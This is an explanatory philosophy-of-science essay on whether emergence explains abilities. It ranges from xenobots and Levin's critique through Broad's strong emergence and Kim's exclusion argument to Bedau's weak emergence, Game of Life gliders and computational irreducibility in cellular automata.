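# Emergence as an explanation of what living and artificial systems can do

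## What it means to explain an ability

If a biologist cuts a patch of future skin from an early embryo of the frog *Xenopus laevis* and leaves it in a dish of salt solution, after about a week the cells will have closed up into a ball that swims by beating the tiny hairs (cilia) on its surface. In *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality*, Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025) call such a body a basal xenobot, and they made theirs without gene editing, drugs or a scaffold. As far as anyone knows, no ancestor of the frog ever lived as a free-swimming ball of skin, so natural selection never had the chance to favour balls that were good at living this way.

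Many people would say that the swimming is *emergent*. Philosophers and scientists use the word for properties of a whole that its parts lack, or that nobody would have guessed from looking at the parts. Examples include the movement of a flock of starlings, the shapes that appear in a computer simulation with very simple rules and, more contentiously, consciousness. British philosophers had a detailed theory of emergence by the 1920s, and in recent decades the word has become common in the science of complex systems. People often cite emergence to explain why a system can do something nobody designed it to do, but it is disputed whether this answers the question.

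A more strictly biological answer treats the swimming as a *by-product*, a trait that exists because selection (or a designer) favoured something else. The skin of a normal frog embryo already contains cells with many cilia, and embryologists have been growing patches of it, called animal caps, for decades. On this view, selection made a good skin, which happens to swim once someone detaches it. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who co-authored the xenobot work, thinks neither answer is sufficient. He argues in *Patterns of Form and Behavior Beyond Emergence* that the form and the behaviour come from an ordered, non-physical space of possible patterns, to which both cells and machines can give access.

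The three answers are more compatible than the debate makes them seem. A by-product of selection can also be emergent, and Levin accepts that evolution explains some forms, such as the ordinary oak leaf.

### What needs explaining

A *competence* is an ability to reach a certain kind of result across varied conditions. Whether a system has one depends on what it does, regardless of whether it wants or feels anything. Levin uses a phrase from William James for much the same idea, "the same goal by different means", and illustrates it with the kidney of the newt. Eight to ten cells normally join to form the wall of a kidney tubule. If experimenters force the cells to carry extra copies of their chromosomes, the cells grow larger and fewer of them join, but the tubule comes out the same. When the cells are gigantic, a single one bends round on itself to enclose the channel, which produces the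 same structure through a different molecular process.

Observation alone is therefore not enough to establish a competence, since the claim covers conditions that may not have come up yet. Somebody has to change the conditions to test it. Levin likewise thinks that nobody can establish agency by observation alone. By this standard, a film of a xenobot going round in circles is evidence of swimming, but not yet evidence of any competence at reaching a destination.

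A *regularity* is weaker. It is a pattern that holds in what happens, whatever the reason. For example, patches of frog skin regularly round up and swim. Another regularity, if true, is that every member of the Greensbury School Board in 1964 was bald, an example from the philosopher Carl Hempel that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. Citing that pattern would not explain why any particular member is bald. A regularity can also need explaining itself, and an accurate record of it does not explain it, just as a bird guidebook does not explain why birds look the way they do.

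Perhaps some regularities have no explanation. A fact with no explanation is a *brute fact*, which is different from a fact whose explanation nobody has found yet. The complaint against emergence sounds much the same whichever is meant, but the two versions need very different support. Most biologists would agree that nobody has fully explained the xenobot, since that only describes the present state of biology. The claim that emergence makes the xenobot inexplicable is much stronger, and it needs an argument that emergence could never lead to an explanation.

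The last term is *physicalism*, the view that the physical facts settle all the facts about the concrete world. If the facts about every particle and field are settled, so are the facts about frogs and stock markets. Levin, in the shorter talk *Platonic Space*, calls physicalism "dead on arrival" because no theory of physics explains why the number *e* has the value it has. But *e* is not a concrete thing, so a physicalist of this kind doesn't have to explain its value in physical terms. To challenge physicalism, Levin needs the further claim that facts about numbers help determine what bodies do in a way the physical facts leave open. He does hold that mathematics determines things in the physical world, but it is a separate question whether it does so in a way that physicalism cannot accommodate.

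### Mechanism, history and alternatives

Someone who asks why the frog cells can swim may want to know how they do it now. The answer describes their cilia and how they beat together. Or the person may want to know how the cells came to be built that way. That answer covers the evolution of frogs and, finally, an experimenter cutting tissue out of an embryo. The person may also be asking why the cells have this ability and not another. Levin notes that the freed cells could instead have died, crawled away from each other, or spread into a flat sheet.

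By Levin's account, biologists accept two kinds of evidence about where a form comes from, and these match the first two questions fairly well. The first is that experimenters can change the form. Levin's group altered the electrical state of the tissue in flatworm fragments, which normally regrow one head and one tail, and the fragments grew two heads with no change to their genes. When the group cut those worms again, the worms kept producing two-headed worms. This is strong evidence about what now determines the number of heads a worm grows, but it leaves open how worms acquired that mechanism. The second kind of evidence is a history of selection that explains why an organism has this form rather than another, and the xenobot has no such history of its own.

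For the third question, Levin uses an example from outside biology. A Halley plot is a picture that a computer draws from a short formula in complex numbers. The picture is intricate, and neither a physical process nor a history of selection accounts for its shape. Levin takes this to show that the explanation of a pattern can lie in mathematics, which seems right. The example supports the claim that a pattern can have an explanation without having a history. But because the picture follows from the formula and the drawing procedure, the example doesn't support the idea that the pattern would be a brute fact unless it came from a further realm.

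For living cells, the third question has no definite content until someone names the alternatives. Why does the patch swim instead of lying still? It has working cilia and no embryo attached. Why is it a ball and not a sheet? Presumably because of how the cells stick to one another and to the dish. Further detail about the mechanism would answer either question. Levin is asking something broader: why, of all the forms that cells with this genome might conceivably take, is this one available to them at all? It isn't obvious that anything remains of the broad question once someone has answered all the narrow ones, and much of the dispute is about whether anything does.

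Confusing the questions also produces bad arguments. Levin objects that the by-product answer would undermine evolution as an explanation, because we cite past selection to explain a creature's specific features, and nothing in the history of frogs points to xenobots. This is a fair point about history, but a defender of the by-product answer need not explain everything by history. Selection explains the cilia, and the present mechanism may explain what they do on a loose ball of skin. The opposite mistake is to treat a full description of how the cilia beat as proof that selection once favoured swimming.

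### What counts as an explanation

Philosophers have proposed several standards for an explanation, and an account of an ability can do well by one and badly by another. The oldest modern standard is Hempel's, from the 1940s. He held that to explain something is to deduce it from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction needs. For example, an astronomer can deduce where Mars will be at a later date from Newton's laws, the masses of the Sun and Mars, and their present positions and velocities. On Hempel's view, the deduction explains the outcome by showing that it was to be expected.

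Deducing a fact is not always enough to explain it. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole and the angle of the sun, and one can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow and the same angle. But the shadow's length does not explain the pole's height, because the height does not depend on it. Likewise, deducing the swimming of the frog cells from rules of cell behaviour, or from the structure of a space of patterns, explains the swimming only if the deduction starts from something the swimming depends on.

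The philosopher James Woodward made dependence the heart of the matter. For Woodward (1997), an explanation should show how the outcome would have changed if the conditions had changed, and so place it among the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. At a distance $r$ from the wire the strength of the field is

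$$E = \frac{\lambda}{2\pi\varepsilon_0 r}$$

where $\lambda$ is the charge per unit of length and $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant. Coulomb's law, together with the shape of the wire, yields this formula. So we learn that the field halves when the distance doubles, and the same law will also tell us what happens if somebody bends the wire into a loop. The colour of the wire has no place in the explanation, because repainting it would change nothing.

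By this standard, some explanations are deeper than others. Galileo's law, $v = gt$, gives the speed of a body that has been falling for a time $t$ near the ground. With Newton's law of gravitation, we can also work out how the speed would differ if the Earth were heavier or the body much higher up, so we can answer more questions about the same fall. For frog cells, finding out which conditions make a difference takes experiments. Pai and colleagues kept their xenobots in a saltier solution than frog embryos normally get, so they also raised some whole embryos in it to check the effect of the salt. Only 6 of about 24,500 gene transcripts changed significantly, so the salt seems to make little difference, at least to gene activity in embryos.

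*Unification* means explaining many facts from fewer assumptions, and it is a standard for a whole body of beliefs more than for any single explanation. Newton brought falling stones and orbiting planets under the same laws, and Maxwell did the same for electricity and magnetism. Philip Kitcher, who worked out the most detailed version of the idea, held that science advances by reusing the same patterns of derivation, and that this reduces "the number of facts we have to accept as ultimate". He also required the patterns to be stringent, meaning they must restrict what fits them. A scheme that allowed every possible outcome would cover many facts without explaining any of them.

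Levin objects to emergence mostly because it fails to unify what scientists discover. He describes them collecting a catalogue of surprising facts in which one entry doesn't help them find the next. He would prefer an ordered space in which understanding one pattern leads to its neighbours. If such a space exists, and its order rules out some abilities as well as allowing others, it would meet Kitcher's standard better than the catalogue does.

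### What people mean by "emergent"

Whether the complaint is fair depends on which of at least three meanings of "emergent" is intended. In the loosest use, an ability is emergent if it surprised somebody. It is *weakly emergent* if it follows from the parts and their rules, but nobody can find it without working through the steps. It is *strongly emergent* if it does not follow from the parts and their laws even in principle. C. D. Broad's 1925 wording, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, is that it cannot be deduced "even in theory" from the most complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes.

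The standard example of weak emergence is the glider in the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A glider is a small shape that travels across the grid. The rules contain nothing about shapes or travel, yet anyone with the rules and the starting position can work out that the glider will appear. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, uses this case to distinguish weak emergence from strong, but defines weak emergence only by the result being unexpected, which blurs it with surprise. It is better to keep the two separate, because familiarity can remove the surprise without changing how the result follows from the rules. Holme (2023), in *A better way of thinking about emergence*, remarks that anyone who has seen computer models of flocking birds would be surprised if a similar model did *not* flock.

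Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, considers weak emergence compatible with physicalism but strong emergence incompatible with it. Chalmers argues that if a phenomenon is strongly emergent, it does not follow from the physical facts, so nature must contain further fundamental laws that connect it to those facts. He thinks consciousness is the one clear case and knows of no compelling evidence for others.

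Levin objects that when we call something emergent, we are only saying that it is a fact that holds in our world. (The abstract of his preprint *Ingressing Minds* has the same phrase, "facts that hold".) He is right about the first use of the word, because an observer's surprise explains nothing about the frog. The objection as it stands fails against weak emergence, because a weakly emergent ability follows from the rules and would have been different if the rules had been suitably different. Someone can wish for a shorter or more general explanation than the long calculation each case needs, and still accept that the calculation is an explanation. The objection does have force against strong emergence, because the connecting laws may well be brute facts that we have to accept without further explanation. A believer in strong emergence can answer that every theory stops at some basic laws,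 and the argument is then about whether these laws are reasonable ones to stop at.

Levin's target combines features of two different views of emergence. He grants that emergence has one advantage, which is that it lets a scientist stay with the physical world and avoid a non-physical space of patterns, but he also describes it as leaving facts that just hold. Weak emergence has that advantage, but its facts are derivable, while strong emergence has underivable facts but gives up physicalism to get them. He could still ask why the mathematics that leads from the rules of the Game of Life to the glider comes out as it does. But then the facts in need of explanation are mathematical, and a biologist who says "emergent" is no worse placed to explain them than anybody else.

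## Strong emergence and laws that cannot be derived

Some philosophers have held that nature contains facts nobody could derive from anything more basic. Levin complains that emergence leaves us with facts that just hold, but these philosophers would not have seen that as a problem. Their best examples came from chemistry.

### Causes that do not add up

Accounts of strong emergence usually start with *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *System of Logic* (1843), which distinguishes two ways in which causes can act together. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up exactly where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. The joint effect is the sum of the separate effects, so anyone who knows what each force does alone can work out what they do together. Chemistry seemed different, because water shows no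 trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of lead and acetic acid. Mill called the laws that apply in such cases *heteropathic*, and he thought living bodies had heteropathic laws of their own. He argued that no amount of knowledge about the gelatine and fibrin in a tongue would let us predict that it can taste. In 1875 George Henry Lewes gave Mill's heteropathic effects the name "emergent".

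However, Mill thought that heteropathic laws can combine with one another in the ordinary additive way, so the complicated facts of life might all follow from a few fairly simple laws of life. He even hoped that chemists would find general rules for predicting a new compound's properties before anyone had made it. He called an effect heteropathic if it wasn't the sum of what its causes would produce separately, and an effect can meet that test and still be derivable. A glider in the Game of Life, for example, isn't the sum of what its squares would do alone, but it follows from the rules.

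### Natural piety and the mathematical archangel

Samuel Alexander went further in *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920). He saw the world as a hierarchy of levels with space and time at the bottom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Alexander* explains. Life, for Alexander, is a new quality with its own laws of behaviour, and the investigator has to accept it as a brute fact, with "natural piety", because "it admits no explanation". But Alexander also called his view a kind of identity theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emergence suggests that he may have been closer to weak emergence than the phrase "natural piety" implies.

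Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, stated the position most carefully. He described three ways to account for the peculiar behaviour of some kind of thing. First, it may contain a special ingredient, such as the "entelechy" that some vitalists thought directs the growth of living bodies. Second, its behaviour may be deducible from its structure and from how its parts behave elsewhere. Someone who had never seen a clock, for example, could predict what it does from a description of its springs and wheels. Third, the parts and their arrangement may completely determine the behaviour even though it can't be deduced in this way, which is strong emergence. Broad thought many people had put up with entelechies only because they hadn't noticed this third option, which needs no special ingredient.

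The deduction might fail because, as Broad pointed out, we can't predict what a whole will do just from how its parts behave separately. We also need the law by which their behaviours combine, and that law never follows from the separate behaviours. Suppose two taps each fill a tank at a known rate. Together they may not fill it at the sum of the two rates, because they may share a pipe, or one may run hot and the other cold, and the volume changes when the water mixes. Even in mechanics, the rule for adding forces came from experiment, which we forget because that simple rule has worked in every case.

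Hilbert and Sartenaer report in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* that later critics said Broad had no reason to treat the laws of motion, but not those of chemistry, as knowable without experience. But Broad already concedes this point in the passage about the taps. His argument needed a contrast between one rule that covers every case and a separate rule for each.

Broad's main example was silver chloride. Whenever silver and chlorine combine in the right proportions, the result has the properties of silver chloride. But as far as Broad knew, no general law gave the properties of any compound from its elements and structure, and no laws about silver compounds and chlorine compounds together gave the properties of this one. A chemist had to examine some silver chloride to learn them. Broad called a law *trans-ordinal* if it connects the properties of wholes with those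 of their simpler parts and nobody can derive it from the laws of those parts. He saw nothing unscientific in such laws. Chemists have to meet an instance before they can discover one, but they can then use it like any other law to make predictions and control things. He admitted, though, that such laws leave the sciences much less unified than we might like.

To distinguish emergent properties from those that are merely hard to predict, Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can see atoms and do any calculation. If chemistry is emergent, even the archangel has to examine a sample of silver chloride to learn what it is like. Broad argued that smells would be emergent even if chemistry were mechanistic. The archangel could then work out that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, with three hydrogen atoms to each nitrogen atom, and that the gas dissolves readily in water. He could also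 predict how ammonia would change the lining of someone's nose and the nerves behind it, but not what it smells like, or even that it smells at all.

### What happened to the chemical cases

In an influential 1992 paper, the philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued that the British emergentists' view was philosophically coherent but false, and attributed its downfall to quantum mechanics. Niels Bohr's model of the atom had shown how an element's chemical behaviour might be explained by its internal structure, and in 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to calculate how two hydrogen atoms form a molecule. Two years later Paul Dirac wrote that physicists now knew all the laws needed for the whole of chemistry, and that the only difficulty was solving the equations. If Dirac was right, anyone able to solve them could predict a compound's chemical behaviour without examining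 a sample.

Hilbert and Sartenaer think McLaughlin has the history wrong. They searched for texts from the period that treat quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism and found none, but they did find several scientists who welcomed it as support. Bohr held that biology must take the existence of life as an elementary fact that has no explanation. On their account, philosophers brought the movement down by arguing that the idea was incoherent and that people like Alexander had declared their facts inexplicable without giving anyone a reason to believe it. This explanation of why emergentism went out of fashion is fairly convincing. It doesn't show that the properties of silver chloride are emergent, though, and Hilbert and Sartenaer choose not to contest McLaughlin's separate claim that the doctrine is false.

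Philosophers still disagree about whether strong emergence occurs in chemistry. Acetone and propionaldehyde consist of the same atoms in the same numbers, arranged differently. Robin Hendry, a philosopher of chemistry, argues that the quantum description of the particles doesn't fully determine which structure a molecule has, so molecular structure may be strongly emergent. Eric Scerri replies that the molecule's interaction with its surroundings may help determine the structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the matter as unresolved. Even if Hendry is right, fewer chemical properties are underivable than Broad thought, because once chemists know a molecule's structure they can calculate many of its other properties.

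### Can an emergent property do anything?

As Wilson describes them, emergent things depend on their physical basis and yet are to some extent autonomous from it, in what they cause as well as in what they are. Jaegwon Kim argued that nobody can have both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument with these premises:

1. An emergent property occurs only when some physical base occurs, and by the laws of nature the base guarantees it.
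2. Emergent properties are real.
3. Emergent properties have effects.
4. Emergent properties are distinct from their bases.
5. Every physical effect has a purely physical cause.

Suppose that thirst is emergent and makes someone's arm move towards a glass. The movement is physical, so by premise 5 it has a physical cause, presumably the brain state on which the thirst depends. But the thirst is also a cause, and it is distinct from the brain state. The movement therefore has two sufficient causes, like a target that two independently thrown rocks hit at the same moment. This can happen occasionally, but Kim found it incredible that it would happen every time an emergent property causes something. The same problem arises if thirst causes only other mental states, because those have physical bases too, and the brain state produces them by producing their bases. Kim's solution was to drop premise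 4 and identify the thirst with the brain state.

Wilson's reply keeps all five premises. She holds that a higher-level property has some of its base's causal powers and no others. Thirst moves the arm through a power that the brain state also has, and that power acts only once, so the case differs from that of the two rocks. The thirst is still distinct from the brain state, which has further powers. If the neurons had fired slightly differently, the person would still have been thirsty and reached for the glass. This seems a good answer, but it defends only weak emergence, because a property whose powers all belong to its base adds nothing fundamentally new.

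Strong emergentists usually reject premise 5 instead, holding that the emergent property contributes something to the physical outcome that the base does not. McLaughlin accepted that this would be consistent with the basic laws of physics. Schrödinger's equation, for example, takes forces or energies as inputs without fixing which ones exist, so a force that arose only in certain complicated arrangements of matter would be one more input. But such a force ought to be detectable, because matter in those arrangements would behave differently than it would under the known forces alone. McLaughlin found "not a scintilla of evidence" for one. This lack of evidence is a worse problem for strong emergence than Kim's argument, which a strong emergentist can escape by denying a premise.

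### Whether brute emergence makes sense

Galen Strawson has a more basic objection. He accepts that liquidity emerges. A single water molecule isn't liquid, but once we learn that the molecules slide past each other instead of locking into a lattice, we can see why a large number of them make a liquid. This explanation uses only properties like shape, charge and motion. Strawson thinks no similar explanation could show how experience arises from matter that is in no way experiential. If experience does come from such matter, he argues, something about the matter must account for it, since otherwise the dependence would be inexplicable "even to God". He compares this to the idea that points with no size could make up an extended object merely by standing in the right relations. Goff writes in *Experiences Don't Sum* that Strawson worries that if we allow brute emergence, we allow anything,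 including something from nothing. Strawson concludes that the ultimate constituents of matter must already involve experience, a view known as panpsychism.

Defenders of strong emergence can reply here too that every theory stops at some basic laws. Symons (2015), in *Physicalism, Scientific Respectability, and Strongly Emergent Properties*, quotes Terence Horgan's version of physicalism, which requires any "unexplained explainers" to lie within physics. Physicalists therefore accept brute facts too, and the disagreement is about where they may occur. Vintiadis (2018), in *There is Nothing (Really) Wrong with Emergent Brute Facts*, asks whether it makes sense to speak of non-physical brute facts. She thinks empirical evidence ultimately decides the question, and that it favours such facts.

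Strawson anticipated this reply. He grants that all our explanations end in things that are simply given, but says that an emergent thing must owe its existence to the nature of its parts and to nothing else. That is a fair demand to make of someone who says that matter alone produces experience, but Broad didn't say that. He would agree that the archangel can't deduce the smell of ammonia from the nature of the parts, which is why he added a law. The law is brute, but it doesn't allow just anything, because it ties one structure to one smell and rules out the others. Broad's view does need a great many such laws, at least one for every irreducible kind of sensory quality, and it is reasonable to count that against it.

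Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong try to meet Strawson's demand by suggesting that the basic constituents of matter have always had dispositions to produce emergent features together. These dispositions take effect only when the constituents form the right structure, so someone watching the early universe would have seen no sign of them, but they would be as fundamental as the dispositions that go with mass and charge. Emergent features would then depend on the nature of the parts without the parts having any experience, though the dispositions themselves remain unexplained.

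Chalmers accepts extra laws for consciousness, and his reasons resemble Broad's. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain could not deduce what it is like to see red. It also seems coherent to imagine a world physically identical to ours with no consciousness in it. Physicalists dispute these arguments, and some argue that the features of experience that seem to resist physical explanation are illusions. But Chalmers agrees with physicalists about chemistry, biology and economics. He thinks an ideal reasoner who had all the physical facts, and all the facts about consciousness, could deduce everything else.

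### Do competences need strong emergence?

Chalmers separates emergent qualities, such as consciousness, from emergent behaviour, where matter in certain arrangements does things that the lower-level laws and the starting conditions do not determine. A xenobot's swimming is a behaviour, like ammonia's solubility in water, rather than a quality, like ammonia's smell. Chalmers isn't sure that any emergent behaviour exists. He thinks it is most likely to be found in quantum measurement, on interpretations in which measuring a system makes its state change abruptly.

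A competence is something a system does, so a strongly emergent competence would have to be emergent behaviour. For the frog cells, that would mean that somewhere in the swimming ball, matter moves in a way that the ordinary physical forces on it don't account for. Failing to predict the swimming isn't enough to establish this. Broad made the same point about breathing. Perhaps no knowledge of non-living things would let us deduce it, but breathing is a movement, and we can deduce the movements of clocks. It is therefore always possible that we fail with breathing because we don't know the body's fine structure well enough or can't do the mathematics. Broad concluded that nobody can positively prove a law of this kind to be emergent.

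A competence is not strongly emergent just because it is directed at a result. Broad observed that a watch has parts arranged to serve a purpose and still runs by ordinary mechanics. He did find it hard to see how living things organised this way could first have arisen from lifeless matter, but that is a question about their history. McLaughlin held that no mental property is emergent if we can analyse it by its function.

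In the newt's kidney, several small cells joined together and one giant cell bent round on itself have many different powers, but both can enclose a channel. Wilson's account suggests understanding the case through this shared power, although it may look harder, as if the result influenced the cells in a way that no particular mechanism could explain. Biologists still have to find out what makes the giant cell bend, but nothing about the case so far suggests that the answer will involve a new fundamental law.

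Some competences may be strongly emergent. Broad suggested that reproduction might have its own trans-ordinal law. But anyone who says this about the frog cells' swimming is assuming an influence that nobody has detected. The swimming may follow from the cells and their arrangement by a calculation too long for anyone to have done. If it feels like something to be a xenobot, Chalmers's arguments would apply to the feeling, but they give no reason to think that physics can't account for the swimming.

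## Weak emergence and what follows from the rules

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau bases his definition on calculations that are long because no shortcut exists, not just because nobody has found one. He considers a system S made of small parts, which change from moment to moment according to a rule D, the *microdynamic*. A *macrostate* is a property of the whole that consists entirely in the states of the parts, such as the number of live cells on a Game of Life grid. A macrostate P of S is weakly emergent if and only if it "can be derived from D and S's external conditions but only by simulation".

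The external conditions are the starting state, anything that later enters from outside and, if the rule involves chance, the outcome of each chance event. Simulating the system means applying the rule to all the parts, one step after another. The words "only by simulation" exclude cases like Galileo's law of falling bodies, which gives the speed after ten seconds without calculating the speed at each earlier second.

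For Bedau, even a calculator of unlimited speed, much like Broad's archangel, would have to take every step of the simulation, though it would finish sooner than we do. Weak emergence therefore doesn't depend on how slowly humans calculate. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau adds that it depends on which derivations exist, not on which ones anybody has found. If someone discovers a short cut to a property, that property was never weakly emergent. He also accepts that weak emergence comes in degrees, since some derivations are only a little shorter than the simulation.

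### The glider, step by step

In Conway's Game of Life, every cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. In *GOL in GOL in HOL*, Myreen and Carneiro (2025) state the rules in a form that a proof-checking program can use. A live cell stays alive at the next step if and only if two or three of its neighbours are alive now. A dead cell comes alive if and only if exactly three of its neighbours are alive now. All the cells update at once.

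Write (column, row) for each cell, with the columns numbered to the right and the rows numbered downwards. One form of the glider consists of the live cells (1,0), (2,1), (0,2), (1,2) and (2,2). The cell (1,0) has only one live neighbour, (2,1), so it dies. So does (0,2), whose only live neighbour is (1,2). The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours and survive. The dead cell (0,1) touches (1,0), (0,2) and (1,2), and the dead cell (1,3) touches all three cells of the bottom row, so both come alive. The dead cell (1,1) has all five as neighbours and stays dead, and no other dead cell has more than two. The same working gives the later steps:

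| Step | Live cells | Cells about to die | Cells about to come alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,0) (2,1) (0,2) (1,2) (2,2) | (1,0) (0,2) | (0,1) (1,3) |
| 1 | (0,1) (2,1) (1,2) (2,2) (1,3) | (0,1) (1,2) | (0,2) (2,3) |
| 2 | (2,1) (0,2) (2,2) (1,3) (2,3) | (2,1) (0,2) | (1,1) (3,2) |
| 3 | (1,1) (2,2) (3,2) (1,3) (2,3) | (1,1) (2,2) | (2,1) (3,3) |
| 4 | (2,1) (3,2) (1,3) (2,3) (3,3) | | |

After four steps the original shape is back, one column to the right and one row down.

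The table doesn't reach step four million, but a short argument does. The rules are the same everywhere on the grid, so moving a pattern and then applying the rules gives the same result as applying the rules and then moving the pattern. If $G$ is the glider and $F$ is one step of the game, the table shows that

$$F^4(G) = G + (1,1)$$

and it follows that

$$F^{4k}(G) = G + (k,k)$$

for every whole number $k$. At step four million the glider is a million cells further along the diagonal. The argument works for any pattern that reappears in a new place, under any rule that is the same everywhere, as long as nothing gets in the way. Myreen and Carneiro proved a precise version of that last condition: two patterns don't affect each other at the next step if no cell is in or next to both of them.

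This is a short cut, so on Bedau's strict definition the glider's position at step four million isn't weakly emergent, even though the glider is the usual illustration of the idea. Bedau in effect agrees, since he includes it among the patterns whose whole future one can derive from a few steps. His better example is the R pentomino, which also has five live cells. It spreads irregularly, throwing off debris and gliders, and settles down only after 1,103 steps. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run it. He doesn't prove that there is no other way. His definition is generally difficult to apply because establishing that something is weakly emergent requires proving that no short cut exists.

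### Speed limits, and whether a simulation explains

In 1970 Conway proved that no finite pattern can travel across an empty grid faster than one cell in four steps diagonally, or one cell in two steps horizontally or vertically. These limits apply even to patterns nobody has found yet. *Spaceship Speed Limits in "B3" Life-Like Cellular Automata* (Johnston, 2009) gives the proof, which we can put in terms of the coordinates above.

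Each cell has a sum, which is its column number plus its row number. If no live cell has a sum above 0 at the start, a cell with a sum of 1 can come alive in the first step only if all three of its neighbours with sums of 0 or less are alive. Cells with higher sums have too few such neighbours to come alive. The cell (1,1), whose sum is 2, is still dead after the second step. To come alive then, it would need three live neighbours, and the only candidates are (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). For (1,0) and (0,1) both to be alive after the first step, (0,−1), (1,−1), (−1,0) and (−1,1) must all have been alive at the start. Those four are neighbours of (0,0), which is too many for (0,0) to be alive after the first step, so (1,1) stays dead. The same goes for every other cell with a sum of 2. The highest sum among the live cells can rise by at most 1 every two steps. A pattern that moves one cell diagonally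 raises it by 2, which takes at least four steps, and a pattern that moves one cell straight down raises it by 1, which takes at least two.

The glider travels exactly at the diagonal limit. Johnston points out that the same limits hold under 4,096 related rules, though the ordinary glider works under only 256 of them. The proof depends on a dead cell coming alive with three live neighbours but not with fewer, and on a live cell not surviving with four or five. If cells could survive with four or five, the proof would fail, and the diagonal limit would be one cell in three steps. This is the kind of information Woodward wanted from an explanation. But the limits don't explain why gliders exist. Some of the 4,096 rules allow no travelling patterns, and even for Life, *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* (2023) lists which permitted speeds and directions are achievable as perhaps the biggest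 gap in what is known.

In the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Conversation with David Resnik 1*, Levin asks whether taking him through the glider's four stages explains it. To him this looks like a simulation, which shows only what happens in that world. He would feel the same about a program that predicted what frog cells do by simulating them faster than they grow.

A bare list of the glider's four shapes would explain very little, but someone who works through the rules also learns that the cell at (1,0) dies because it has only one live neighbour, and that it would have survived with one or two more. This explains each change, though narrowly. Bedau grants that derivations by simulation are full of accidental detail, may be too unstructured for anyone to take in, and can hide a simpler account. For the glider, a simpler account exists and follows from the same rules, so anyone who calls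 the glider emergent can accept Levin's complaint about step-by-step explanations and offer him a better one. For the R pentomino, there may be no better explanation, and whether its fate would then be a brute fact is a separate question.

### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if there is no faster way to predict its outcome than to run it. Bedau equates this with weak emergence. Much of the research concerns elementary cellular automata, which are even simpler than Life. Each is a row of cells that are on or off, and a cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of the cells on either side. Three cells can be on or off in eight combinations, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Under rule 110, an off cell copies its right-hand neighbour, and an on cell stays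 on unless both its neighbours are on. Matthew Cook proved that this rule is *universal*, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can.

A quick way to predict rule 110 would give a quick way to get the result of any computation, so a universal rule is a good candidate for irreducibility. It is less clear exactly what this establishes. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, concede that the definition of irreducibility is somewhat loose, because it isn't always obvious how to compare the running times of different kinds of computer. A table of what every short stretch of cells does over ten steps would let a computer jump ahead ten steps at a time, so the claim has to be that no method is *drastically* faster than running the rule step by step. *The Serial Scaling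 Hypothesis* (2025) relies on a more precise result, that predicting rule 110 is "P-complete". This means that dividing the work among many processors can't speed it up dramatically, given an assumption that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved.

Exhaustive search can also prove irreducibility within a small class of programs. In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, Wolfram ran all 4,096 Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape) with two internal states and two symbols. Together, these machines compute 189 different functions that give an answer for every input. For eight of these functions, even the fastest of the machines needs around $2n^2$ steps in the worst case for an input of $n$ digits, though a larger machine might need fewer.

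The parts of an irreducible system can be very simple. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, built rule 110 out of three other rules, each of which soon settles into a frozen or repeating pattern when it governs a whole row. Noronha assigned the three rules to the cells in a repeating order, so that each block of three cells stands for one cell of rule 110 and three steps of the mixture reproduce one step of rule 110. All three rules treat left and right alike, while rule 110 does not, so the difference between left and right comes entirely from the order of the rules. Two alternating rules wouldn't be enough, because their order is the same from either direction. The row can do what none of its rules could do alone, yet everything it does follows from the rules and their arrangement. However, Noronha found that the mixture takes more information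 to specify than rule 110 does.

### Predicting less

An irreducible process may still be predictable for someone who wants less detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for *coarse-grained* descriptions of all 256 elementary rules. They divided the row into blocks of $N$ cells and used a function $P$ to turn each block into a single coarse cell, discarding some of the information. Then they looked for a rule $g$ for the coarse cells such that

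$$P(f^N(a)) = g(P(a))$$

for every starting row $a$, where $f$ is one step of the original rule. Running the original for $N$ steps and then blurring the result has to give exactly what one gets by blurring first and running the coarse rule for one step.

They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. But a solid run of three or more on cells loses one cell from each end at every step, and no new run of that length ever forms. So if a coarse cell is on only when all three cells in its block are on, the coarse cells follow rule 128, under which a cell stays on only if both its neighbours are on too. Rule 128 can then be used to follow the large solid regions without tracking the rest of the pattern.

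This result is limited, because nobody had proved rule 146 irreducible. The only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible was rule 110, and the simple description they found for it is trivial. Rule 110 never produces the sequence off-on-off-on-off, so a coarse cell that is on only for that sequence stays off after the first step. They also note that one could run rules 110 and 128 side by side in the same cells and then ignore rule 110. The combined system is irreducible and has a useful coarse description, but the example is rather artificial. In their longer paper, they argue that the rules governing large scales tend to be simple, so the probability of finding a coarse description approaches 1 as the blocks get larger.

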